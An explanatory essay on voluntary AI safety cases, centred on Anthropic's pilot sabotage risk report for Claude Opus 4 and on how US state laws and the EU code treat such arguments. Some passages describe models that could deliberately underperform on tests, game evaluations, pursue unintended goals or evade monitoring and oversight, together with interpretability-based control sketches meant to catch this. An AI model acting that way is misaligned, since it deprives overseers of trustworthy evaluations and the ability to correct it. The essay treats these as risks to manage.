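# Voluntary pilot safety cases for AI before the law requires them

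## What a pilot safety case is

A safety case is a document that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries have written them for decades. Since 2024, researchers, a British government institute and some AI companies have been working out how to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They worry mostly about catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, or one that pursues goals its developer never intended. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the first complete attempt for a model in public use in October 2025, as a trial run that no law or company rule required.

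### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a teacher wants to take thirty children over an old footbridge. Her claim is that the bridge will hold thirty children walking across it on a dry day. Her evidence is a test from last spring, when an engineer piled two tonnes of sandbags on the bridge and found no damage. Her argument, which connects the two, is that thirty children weigh well under two tonnes and nothing has happened to the bridge since spring. Once she has written this down, a colleague can see what to question. The river may have flooded in the autumn, and a test with still sandbags doesn't show whether the bridge will hold children who jump. The case is weaker than it looked, and nobody could have found that out from the test result alone.

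In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues divide a safety case into a claim, an argument and evidence. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) list the scope as a fourth part (in the example, thirty children walking in dry weather). They also set two conditions that rule out much of what companies publish about safety. The claim has to be about an outcome, so "we tested the model with the best available methods" doesn't qualify, even if it's true. The developer also bears the burden of proof, which means everyone assumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

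They also sketched what a case for an imaginary AI model might look like. The developer claims that the chance of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths is below one in ten million per year, and argues that the model couldn't do such harm even if it tried. The developer asks experts which capabilities would make a catastrophe possible, tests the model for each of them, hires outsiders to attack it, and forecasts how much it might improve after release as people find better ways to use it. The case allows for about a year's worth of such improvement, and once the model has improved that much, the developer has to write a new case.

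The sketch was only an illustration, offered without any claim that a case built this way would be sound. The hard part is justifying the number. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues listed both how to word the top claim and how to measure confidence in an argument as unsolved problems, so a developer who wrote "one in ten million" today would have no agreed way to support it.

### System cards and safety frameworks

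Frontier developers already publish safety frameworks and system cards, which are easily mistaken for safety cases. A safety framework is a company-wide policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) counts eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. A system card is a developer's report on a particular model's test results and safeguards, published with the model.

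A developer's framework might allow any model that scores below a certain mark on a test of weapons knowledge to be released with ordinary protections. If the system card for a new model shows a score below that mark, a reader with both documents knows that the company followed its own rule, but not whether the rule was any good. The reader still doesn't know why the company chose that mark, or why a low score on this test means that millions of people can safely use the model. Buhl and colleagues argue that a developer that only shows it followed its framework has not written a safety case, because a safety case has to justify the framework too.

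A company can also use safety cases within its framework. It can't list in advance the right safeguards for a model that nobody understands yet, but it can promise to show later that its safeguards are enough. Anthropic's policy used to contain such a promise.

### What makes a case a pilot

The version of the policy in force in 2025 required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. This case would identify the most pressing risks from misalignment (a model pursuing goals or behaving in ways its developer did not intend) and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level. No model had reached that threshold, but Anthropic wrote a trial version about Claude Opus 4, its most capable model when drafting began.

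Anthropic (2025) described the report as "not currently load-bearing", meaning that no decision under its policy depended on it. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, most evidence collection ended on 20 August, and the report appeared on 28 October. By then Anthropic had released two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which it said the report did not cover. An alarming conclusion would have come too late to affect the release of Opus 4, though it might well have changed what the company did next.

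The pilot tested whether Anthropic could write a safety case good enough to base a decision on. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) gives its aims as spotting early the problems that a required case would run into, finding gaps in the company's current safety measures, and trying out a procedure for internal and external review. A pilot on a fairly weak model is a good test of the review procedure but a poorer test of the safety argument. Part of the reassurance about Opus 4 came from its limitations, and Anthropic expected that models in the near future might be able to subvert many of the assessments it had used.

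The distinction between a pilot and a required safety case can also blur. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced in its policy log that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold either, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore published a sabotage risk report for that model as well, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. The new report was formally as voluntary as the pilot, but in practice it was already helping to compensate for a threshold test that Anthropic no longer fully trusted.

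### From proposals to a finished report

The idea had developed quickly. In March 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer might make into four kinds in *Safety Cases*. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. Fourth, for much more powerful systems, the developer might defer to AI advisers that have earned credibility. That October, Buhl, Sett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI described how companies and regulators could use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of the field, treats these two papers as its starting points and the UK institute's work as building directly on the first.

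Anthropic's early contribution, also from 2024, was a set of three argument sketches. Anthropic imagined a developer whose tests could not rule out that its model was able to cause a catastrophe, or that it could deliberately do badly on tests and undermine the monitoring. The problem is circular because the model might be gaming the tests that would normally settle the matter. In one sketch, the developer tries to get around this by reading the model's internal activity. It finds patterns associated with deception or harmful plans, ends any session in which the worst of them appear, and checks the detectors on models that researchers have trained to misbehave on purpose. All the evidence was invented, and Anthropic said it had assumed the experiments would turn out well. Even so, it judged that none of the three sketches fully dealt with the risk. It also guessed that a full safety case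 could easily run to hundreds of pages.

The UK's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, had meanwhile announced in *Safety cases at AISI* that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed. Its researchers distinguish a sketch, which is a best guess at the argument for a particular system, from a template, which is a rough argument with blanks for a developer to fill in. The institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, written with the Centre for the Governance of AI, is for showing that a model lacks the skills for offensive cyber operations. It came out in December 2024, according to the dated list on the institute's *Safety Cases* page. In 2025 the institute added a sketch based on AI control (measures meant to hold even if the model is trying to cause harm) in January, one based on debate between AI systems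 in May, and an example case for safeguards against misuse in June. Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to make robust arguments that frontier systems are safe, and that full and correct safety cases were therefore not yet possible.

No developer had yet made a full safety argument about a model that people were already using. Anthropic's October 2025 report did so for one kind of danger, sabotage by the model itself, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Bowman and colleagues knew of no comparable document from another frontier developer. Anthropic had the report reviewed by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities and dangers of AI models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but disputed parts of the reasoning.

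### Why Anthropic calls it a risk report

Anthropic did not call the document a safety case, or an affirmative case either. Bowman and colleagues explain that both names could imply that the company had reached some level of safety fixed in advance. They were describing the risk as they found it. The lead author gave a further reason in a talk a month later. In other fields, said Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the term suggests rigorous methods that rest on decades of failure statistics, and AI safety has nothing like that yet. (As the title shows, he was happy enough to use the stronger name informally.)

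The two differ little on the page. The pilot opens by arguing that Anthropic's models "do not pose a significant risk" of the kind in question, which is a claim about an outcome, and then supports it with argument and evidence. But the authors could not agree on a probability, and nobody had said beforehand how much risk would count as significant, so a reader can't say that Opus 4 passed.

The difference between a safety case and a risk report matters more for what the company has to do afterwards. A safety case fails if its argument doesn't show that the system is safe enough, and if a rule ties release to the case, the developer then can't release the system. A risk report can conclude that the risk is high and still be a good report.

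Anthropic has since built its policy around the weaker document. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the duty to write an affirmative case, and the implied promise to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptable, with regular Risk Reports. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a report every three to six months, in which it must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It also commits to maintaining the safeguards it describes or reporting any changes. These are real obligations, but mostly to disclose information. Williams and Freund came to support the new policy on balance, largely because of this openness. They still worry that if Anthropic reported an unacceptable risk and defended the release anyway, it would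 face less of an outcry than it would have for breaking a promise to pause.

Outsiders can learn more from the new reports than from a system card. The first one under the new policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February, covers the company's activities as a whole, including models it runs only internally. It covers security and safeguards as well as the models' abilities, and gives an overall verdict on each category of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August also has a new layout. Its section on misalignment has a core argument and eight numbered claims, several of them split into sub-claims, and one of the eight is that the list of threats is good enough. This looks a lot more like a safety case than the pilot did.

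Part of the stronger commitment remains. Anthropic now recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety once its models cross certain thresholds, but it doesn't promise to do so itself whatever its rivals do. If it is confident that the other relevant developers are following the recommendations, it aims to follow them too. If it has built, or is about to build, a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or loses its lead. Anthropic itself would judge whether such a situation had arisen, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

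## What AI law requires and what it leaves voluntary

No American law requires an AI developer to write a safety case. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, but none requires them to argue that a model is safe enough. The European Union comes much closer, because a developer that follows its code of practice has to explain to a regulator why the risk from each new model is acceptable. The full explanation can stay confidential, though, so a public argument like Anthropic's pilot goes beyond what these laws require.

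California's law has applied since the start of 2026, and companies that signed the EU code have had to follow it since August 2025. New York's law and part of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties in the Illinois law start a year later.

| Law | Applies from | Main documents | Who receives them | Outside check | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Framework; summaries of risk assessments for each new model; regular summaries on internal use | The public; Office of Emergency Services for internal use | None | $1 million per violation |
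| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As in California, with a framework "in detail" | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As in California, plus an audit report | The public; state emergency agency and attorney general | Yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
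| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Framework; model report justifying the risk | European AI Office | Outside evaluators test new models, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Article 101 of the AI Act sets out the European fines. The enforcement date comes from *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a January guide for staff at AI companies.

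All three states put their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The EU's threshold is lower, at 10²⁵ operations, but the experts who drafted the relevant part of its code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They gave Claude Opus 4, the subject of Anthropic's pilot, as an example of a model they had in mind.

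### Frameworks and summaries in three states

The California Legislature acted first with *SB 53* (2025), which requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten matters. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors and its protection against theft of the model. When it releases a new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

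In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) expected this to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. The law still falls far short of requiring a safety case. Suppose a company promises in its framework that its head of safety will review the test results before every release. It then reports that its new model crossed a threshold for biological weapons, that the company added filters to block dangerous answers, and that an outside firm spent a week testing them. As long as all this is true and the framework covers the other required topics, the company has complied with the law. It doesn't have to claim that the remaining risk is acceptable or explain why a week of testing was enough. It may even release a model whose assessment came out badly, unless its own framework rules that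 out.

One provision bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The provision isn't limited to documents the law requires, so it appears to cover voluntary risk reports too. A large developer can choose whether to publish a safety case, but the state attorney general can sue if the developer knowingly overstates how safe its model is. This gives a cautious company a reason to write less, since a longer argument contains more statements that might turn out to be misleading. The good faith exception should reduce that legal risk, especially if the report is open about its weak points.

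The act's rules on models that a company uses internally are the closest to the subject of Anthropic's pilot. A large developer's framework must cover the risk that such a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The act doesn't give the office power to test a model or demand the full assessment, so the office can read a company's conclusions but can't check them. Employees who work on these risks are better able to check them, and the law protects these employees from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the attorney general.

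New York began with tougher penalties and then moved towards California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

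The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to cover the same ten matters as in California. But the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California only requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. Morrison Foerster treats the two requirements as identical, while Kodama and Chen think New York's demands more detail. Whether it does will probably depend on the new office that runs the law, which can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office is not obliged to ask developers for the reasoning behind their assessments, but it might use this power to do so, which would bring New York closer to requiring safety cases.

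Illinois also requires an independent audit of these developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that no other state does. Early proposals in California included an audit requirement, according to the law firm Steptoe, but the final law did not. The Illinois bill passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July.

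The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the company and its auditor from having any financial interest in each other apart from the audit fee, which can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. It then reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, describes any serious deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company has 30 days to publish a redacted version of the report and send that version to the state.

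An auditor could still give a clean report to a company that faithfully followed a poor framework because, as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) puts it, the audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards. But an auditor may be able to go further. The audit has to cover all the duties in the same section of the act, and that section also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To check compliance with the ban properly, an auditor would have to judge whether the company's claims about its models are reasonable, which is close to reviewing a safety case. Perhaps few people are qualified to do this. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) complain in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that does not exist.

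### The European model report

The EU's AI Act sets four duties for providers of the most advanced models, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce what the act calls systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Code of Practice describes in much more detail one way to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers must meet the duties whether or not they sign.

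Companies that sign the code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, as CSET explains. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta didn't, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way. Kodama and Chen quote European guidelines that suggest such companies compare their own measures with those in the code and warn them to expect more requests for information.

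The most relevant document is the Safety and Security Model Report. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company sends this report to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, when it puts a new model on the market. The report must include a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, with the safety margins the company has allowed. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and how the company decided to go ahead.

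In the same report, a company has to provide all the test results that bear on the risk, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also describes its safeguards and their limitations, and attaches any available reports from outside evaluators. The company has committed to go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, a promise that none of the state laws requires.

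This report meets Buhl and colleagues' definition of a safety case, though it goes by another name. It contains a claim about an outcome, supported by an argument and evidence, and the company sets the scope by describing the model versions and their expected use. The report can also expire, much like the case in their sketch, which allowed for only a year's worth of improvement in the model. The company must update the report if one of the listed conditions occurs. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

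The company that added filters against biological weapons would have to explain far more in Europe than in California. In Europe, it would have to argue that the filters reduce the risk enough, show how much safety margin it had left in case its tests had underestimated the model, and name what could overturn its conclusion, such as somebody finding a reliable way around the filters.

The code still lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. The company must define measurable risk tiers and justify using them, but it sets the tiers itself. It may also describe the risk with a word like "moderate", whereas Buhl and colleagues' hypothetical developer had to defend a figure of one in ten million. Two companies could therefore reach the same verdict by different standards. The code also doesn't require the AI Office to approve the report before release. If the office considers a company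 to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it immediately sends a shorter one with the justification.

The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, while the public gets only summaries, and only where the company has to publish them. Outside evaluators help test most new models, and Kodama and Chen note that the code recommends giving them at least twenty business days with a model. These evaluators test the model, but the code doesn't require any outsider to review the company's argument and publish disagreements with it, as METR did for Anthropic's pilot.

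### Why companies keep two frameworks

All these laws build on what companies were already doing. The California Legislature observed in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. New York's legislators repeated the point almost word for word. A developer can meet the duty to report on a new model by putting the information in its system card, which it would probably have published anyway. The EU code also starts from a company framework, though CSET judges that the chapter as a whole goes far beyond current industry practice.

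Writing a safety framework becomes riskier for a company once the law requires it to follow what it wrote. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies that used to try out ambitious commitments now need legal advice before making them.

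Anthropic and OpenAI each have one document for legal compliance and another for voluntary policy. Anthropic has its Frontier Compliance Framework and its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, while OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework and its older Preparedness Framework. Each company can limit the compliance document to what it is confident it will do and revise the voluntary one as it learns. This arrangement suits pilot safety cases because a company will more readily try a new kind of argument if it can drop it without breaking the law.

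Leaving safety cases voluntary also makes promises to write them easier to withdraw. Anthropic's duty to write an affirmative case was a voluntary promise, and the company removed it from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The state can hold a company to its voluntary policy only so far as that policy counts as part of the company's legal framework.

Still, a compliance framework and a voluntary policy differ less than they seem to. A company can rewrite its compliance framework too, without approval from any California regulator, as long as the framework still covers the required topics and the company publishes its reasons. The law also applies in part to voluntary policies, because the ban on misleading statements covers what a developer tells the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, whatever the document is called. A company would be taking a legal risk if its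 voluntary policy described safeguards it knew it wasn't using.

### Should companies write their own rules?

If governments regulate AI before they know enough, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, the harm may come first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that California's law is a way to avoid both problems. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices, but it makes them disclose the evidence so that public bodies can check it. Lawmakers can use what they learn to write better rules later.

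A legal duty also applies to companies that would rather publish nothing, and it stops the others from quietly giving up the practice when it becomes inconvenient. Because every large developer has to publish documents on the same ten topics, readers can more easily notice what one of them has left out.

A law that only holds companies to the promises in their own frameworks rewards vague frameworks. A developer that promises four weeks of testing by outside experts for every model, but allows them only three, has broken its framework and may have to pay a fine. Another developer that promises to consider outside testing where appropriate, considers it, and does none has complied, although it did far less. Adding an audit doesn't solve the problem, because an auditor who compares the second company's conduct with its promise will find nothing wrong.

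New York's demand for detail might limit this, if the new office takes it seriously. The EU code goes further by requiring companies to justify their standards as well as follow them. In California, the objection seems right for now. Public bodies there receive summaries but have little power to check them, so the state mostly has to trust the companies. Ziosi and colleagues see the law as a critical first step but say California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models. They also disclose that one of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the state office that receives the companies' summaries, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These contributors are not distant observers, though that is no reason to dismiss the argument.

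The fines are also a weak incentive. A million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Bad publicity may worry them more. Malackowski and Malackowski point out that Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the Illinois law. This could mean that the companies think audits are useful, or that they expect them to be easy to pass. Supporters can reply that the current rules are only a start, as voluntary schemes in other industries have sometimes been, and that it's easier to raise a standard once everyone is publishing.

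### Whether federal law will replace the state laws

For now, the states are setting the terms for the whole country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions fit, because a developer could probably write one framework for all three states but will have to deal with three sets of officials and different deadlines. It has 15 days to report most critical safety incidents in California, and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

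In April 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine reported on a White House executive order and policy framework aimed at overriding state AI laws. California's legislators wrote their law so that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. They and New York's legislators also let the responsible state offices accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of the state's. Illinois lets developers comply by following federal rules instead, but only if those rules also require independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's.

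In November, Ziosi and colleagues described the federal government as still grappling with these questions and hoped it would learn from California's experience. If Congress overrode the state laws without imposing similar duties, the European model report would be the strongest legal duty left for American developers. Since most of that report can stay confidential, the public would again depend largely on what the companies chose to publish.

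## Why developers publish before they must

The law does not require developers to publish a full argument for a model's safety. Anthropic has given three reasons for doing so: it wanted to practice for a duty it expected to face, it wanted to find weaknesses early, and it hopes governments will turn good voluntary practice into law. It says less about winning trust, which outsiders tend to see as a large part of the appeal. The idea that a published argument would help a company in court comes from legal scholars.

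### Practice for a duty Anthropic later dropped

Anthropic had written the duty itself in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy relied on if-then promises. If a model became capable enough to help somebody make a biological weapon, for instance, the company would have to apply stricter safeguards. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels and described levels 2 and 3 in detail. It left the higher levels mostly blank because it didn't yet know what models several generations away would need.

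Anthropic gradually replaced fixed rules with arguments, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0. In October 2024 the company stopped specifying its tests in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the danger thresholds. It also added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research, which it split in two in March 2025. Crossing the lower threshold would have triggered a requirement for an affirmative case on misalignment, for which the pilot was a rehearsal.

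The pilot, which was practice for the earlier policy, appeared in October 2025. Less than four months later, Version 3.0 removed the duty. Holden Karnofsky, one of the pilot's four authors, led the rewrite. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says he had been pushing for it since February 2025, eight months before the pilot appeared.

The stated motive could still be true. The new risk reports need much the same kind of argument, and the new policy will require Anthropic to get an outside review of some of them. This applies to any report that covers a model able to double the pace of AI progress, if the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. Karnofsky says that promising this review for later puts pressure on the company to gain experience now. But Anthropic was free to cancel the duty it was practicing for, so practice can't be the whole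 explanation.

Before he joined Anthropic full-time, Karnofsky (2024) made a more general case for starting early. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, he argued that research alone might take decades to produce mature methods. He thought companies should release their safety practices in a rough state and keep improving them, as they would the first version of a product. He also suggested that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises its framework and whether it settles the questions it left open. Anthropic does well on revision, at least, having issued four more versions of its policy between April and July 2026.

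### Why the policy changed

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company pauses development to build better safeguards while others continue, the least careful developers will determine how fast AI advances, and the careful company will no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported.

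It had also turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial was inconclusive. A company in that position can add safeguards as a precaution, but it will struggle to persuade governments or rivals to act. Some of the safeguards that the old policy implied for later models may also be more than any single company can achieve. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged its own highest security standard currently impossible to meet.

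Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds would have forced the company to pause or slow down. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. The writers of any safety case that can stop a release face the same pressure. Karnofsky expects risk reports to be more honest because their writers face less of it.

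The critics mostly accept that Anthropic wasn't going to pause, but they object to what the company had led people to believe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that it broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and that it should be trusted less even if breaking them was right. He gives it credit for saying so before a difficult release forced it to. In a second post, Mowshowitz complains that nothing in the new policy would stop Anthropic from releasing a finished model. Anthropic both makes the argument for safety and judges it, and he thinks a company can always convince itself if enough is at stake.

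Anthropic had also dropped an earlier promise. In 2023 it said it would define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections before fully meeting that commitment. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked.

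Williams and Freund are less troubled, partly because the old promise already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protection. But they think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, for whatever reason, also weakened or voided their pause pledges.

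The new policy seems to restrain releases less, as Mowshowitz argues, and to make candour easier, as Karnofsky argues. If Anthropic would never have paused, the old promise mainly gave people false comfort.

### Finding weaknesses early

Before it began the pilot, Anthropic had some evidence that writing things up was useful. In May 2025 it published a report on its protections against chemical and biological misuse. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, says that collecting the information in one place gave the company a much better idea of its biggest weaknesses and of which parts of the argument mattered most. A weakness found this way does less harm while models are still fairly limited, because the company can fix it before anyone relies on the argument.

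This explains why a company would write a safety case, but the company could do that without publishing it. According to Karnofsky, publication adds pressure to keep the safeguards in place. When staff later proposed to loosen the filters or exempt a customer from them, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. An internal report could create some of that pressure, but a company can more easily forget a document that nobody outside has seen.

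### Influence on later rules

Anthropic openly wants to influence the law. It calls its strategy a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a practice is workable, others copy it, and governments eventually require it. Karnofsky, who helped devise the idea of such policies in 2023, hoped that voluntary practices would become the minimum standard if politicians took AI risk seriously. If they didn't, he thought, voluntary practices might be the best anyone could get. In his experience since then, lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do.

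There is good evidence that publishing a safety framework early influences other developers and lawmakers, since other developers copied Anthropic's and several laws now require one. There is little evidence yet that publishing a safety argument has the same effect. The European code had already called for a justification of the risks when the pilot came out, and no American state has done the same since.

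Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy says the best arrangement is probably for outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are adequate. Karnofsky compares this to how the US Food and Drug Administration works, where developers can make their case as they see fit as long as they cover certain topics. A finished report is useful to anyone proposing such a law, because it shows that a company can write one and still run its business.

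A less flattering explanation is that a developer who writes the first example can set the standard at a level it already meets. In autumn 2026, a draft federal bill written by Anthropic leaked. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprinted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the bill better. But he said it had argued for a stronger California law than the one that passed, and that he had publicly called for governments to have the power to block releases. Anthropic may well want strict rules and also want to be the one that writes them.

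### Trust

Anthropic has said less about reputation as a reason to publish. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it says it wants outside reviewers' judgements to carry weight with the public and its own employees. In its prospectus, it warns investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It clearly thinks a reputation for safety is worth money, but it doesn't say in either document that risk reports earn that reputation.

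The reputation does seem to attract staff. The State of AI describes an employee named Coxon, who joined in 2026 because of it and later said that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving. Caution can put customers off, however. Amodei says that biologists joke about how much Anthropic's filters block, and that rivals sometimes advertise their models as more permissive. Those customers are reacting to the safeguards, though, and it's hard to know whether any of them has read a risk report.

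Governments probably have more use for the reports. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that most of what outsiders know about the risks comes from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. Officials who have to rely on a company's word would presumably prefer to see its reasoning.

### A better position in court

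Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary safety standards already have some legal force in the United States. In a negligence suit, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and industry practice is only one factor. They cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat without a working radio receiver lost its cargo. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court still found fault because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo.

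The same reasoning could apply to a safety case. Suppose writing one properly costs $5 million and lowers the chance of a $50 billion accident by one in a thousand. On average it saves $50 million, so a court might call a company careless for not writing one, even if none of its competitors had. A company that had written one could show the court its reasoning.

Kierans and colleagues also cite nuclear security research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. Anthropic told investors that it may not be able to insure itself adequately against the harm its models could cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

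The argument is plausible, but it doesn't appear among the reasons Anthropic gave for the pilot or for version 3.0, and the supporting research comes from a different industry. A published report can also be used against the company. If a company writes that its monitoring misses some internal use of a model, and that gap then leads to an accident, it can't claim the accident was unforeseeable. The report would protect a company that had closed the gap or had a good reason for leaving it open, but one that ignored the problem after documenting it might be worse off than if it had written nothing.

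### When publishing is evidence of care

Outsiders want to know whether a company is careful, but even a careless company wants to appear careful. A published report helps outsiders tell the difference only if a careless company would struggle to produce a similar one.

Suppose that public trust is worth $10 million to a company, and that a long safety report takes $2 million of staff time. Careful and careless companies will both pay for one, so readers can't tell from a report which kind of company wrote it. Now suppose that the report must include the findings of an outside reviewer who has seen the company's records. The findings cost a careful company another $1 million in embarrassment and a careless one another $20 million, because the reviewer finds far worse problems there. Publishing now costs the careful company $3 million and the careless one $22 million. Only the careful company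 gains by it, so readers have good reason to trust a company that publishes.

In his reply to Calvin, Amodei counted Anthropic's many detailed reports among the things it had done for safety at a commercial cost. The effort is real, but any rich company can hire people to write long reports, so length and detail are weak evidence on their own, and general promises are weaker still. Even Karnofsky now expects companies to compete on the quality of their actual reports, because the wording of a policy like Anthropic's can't prevent perfunctory ones.

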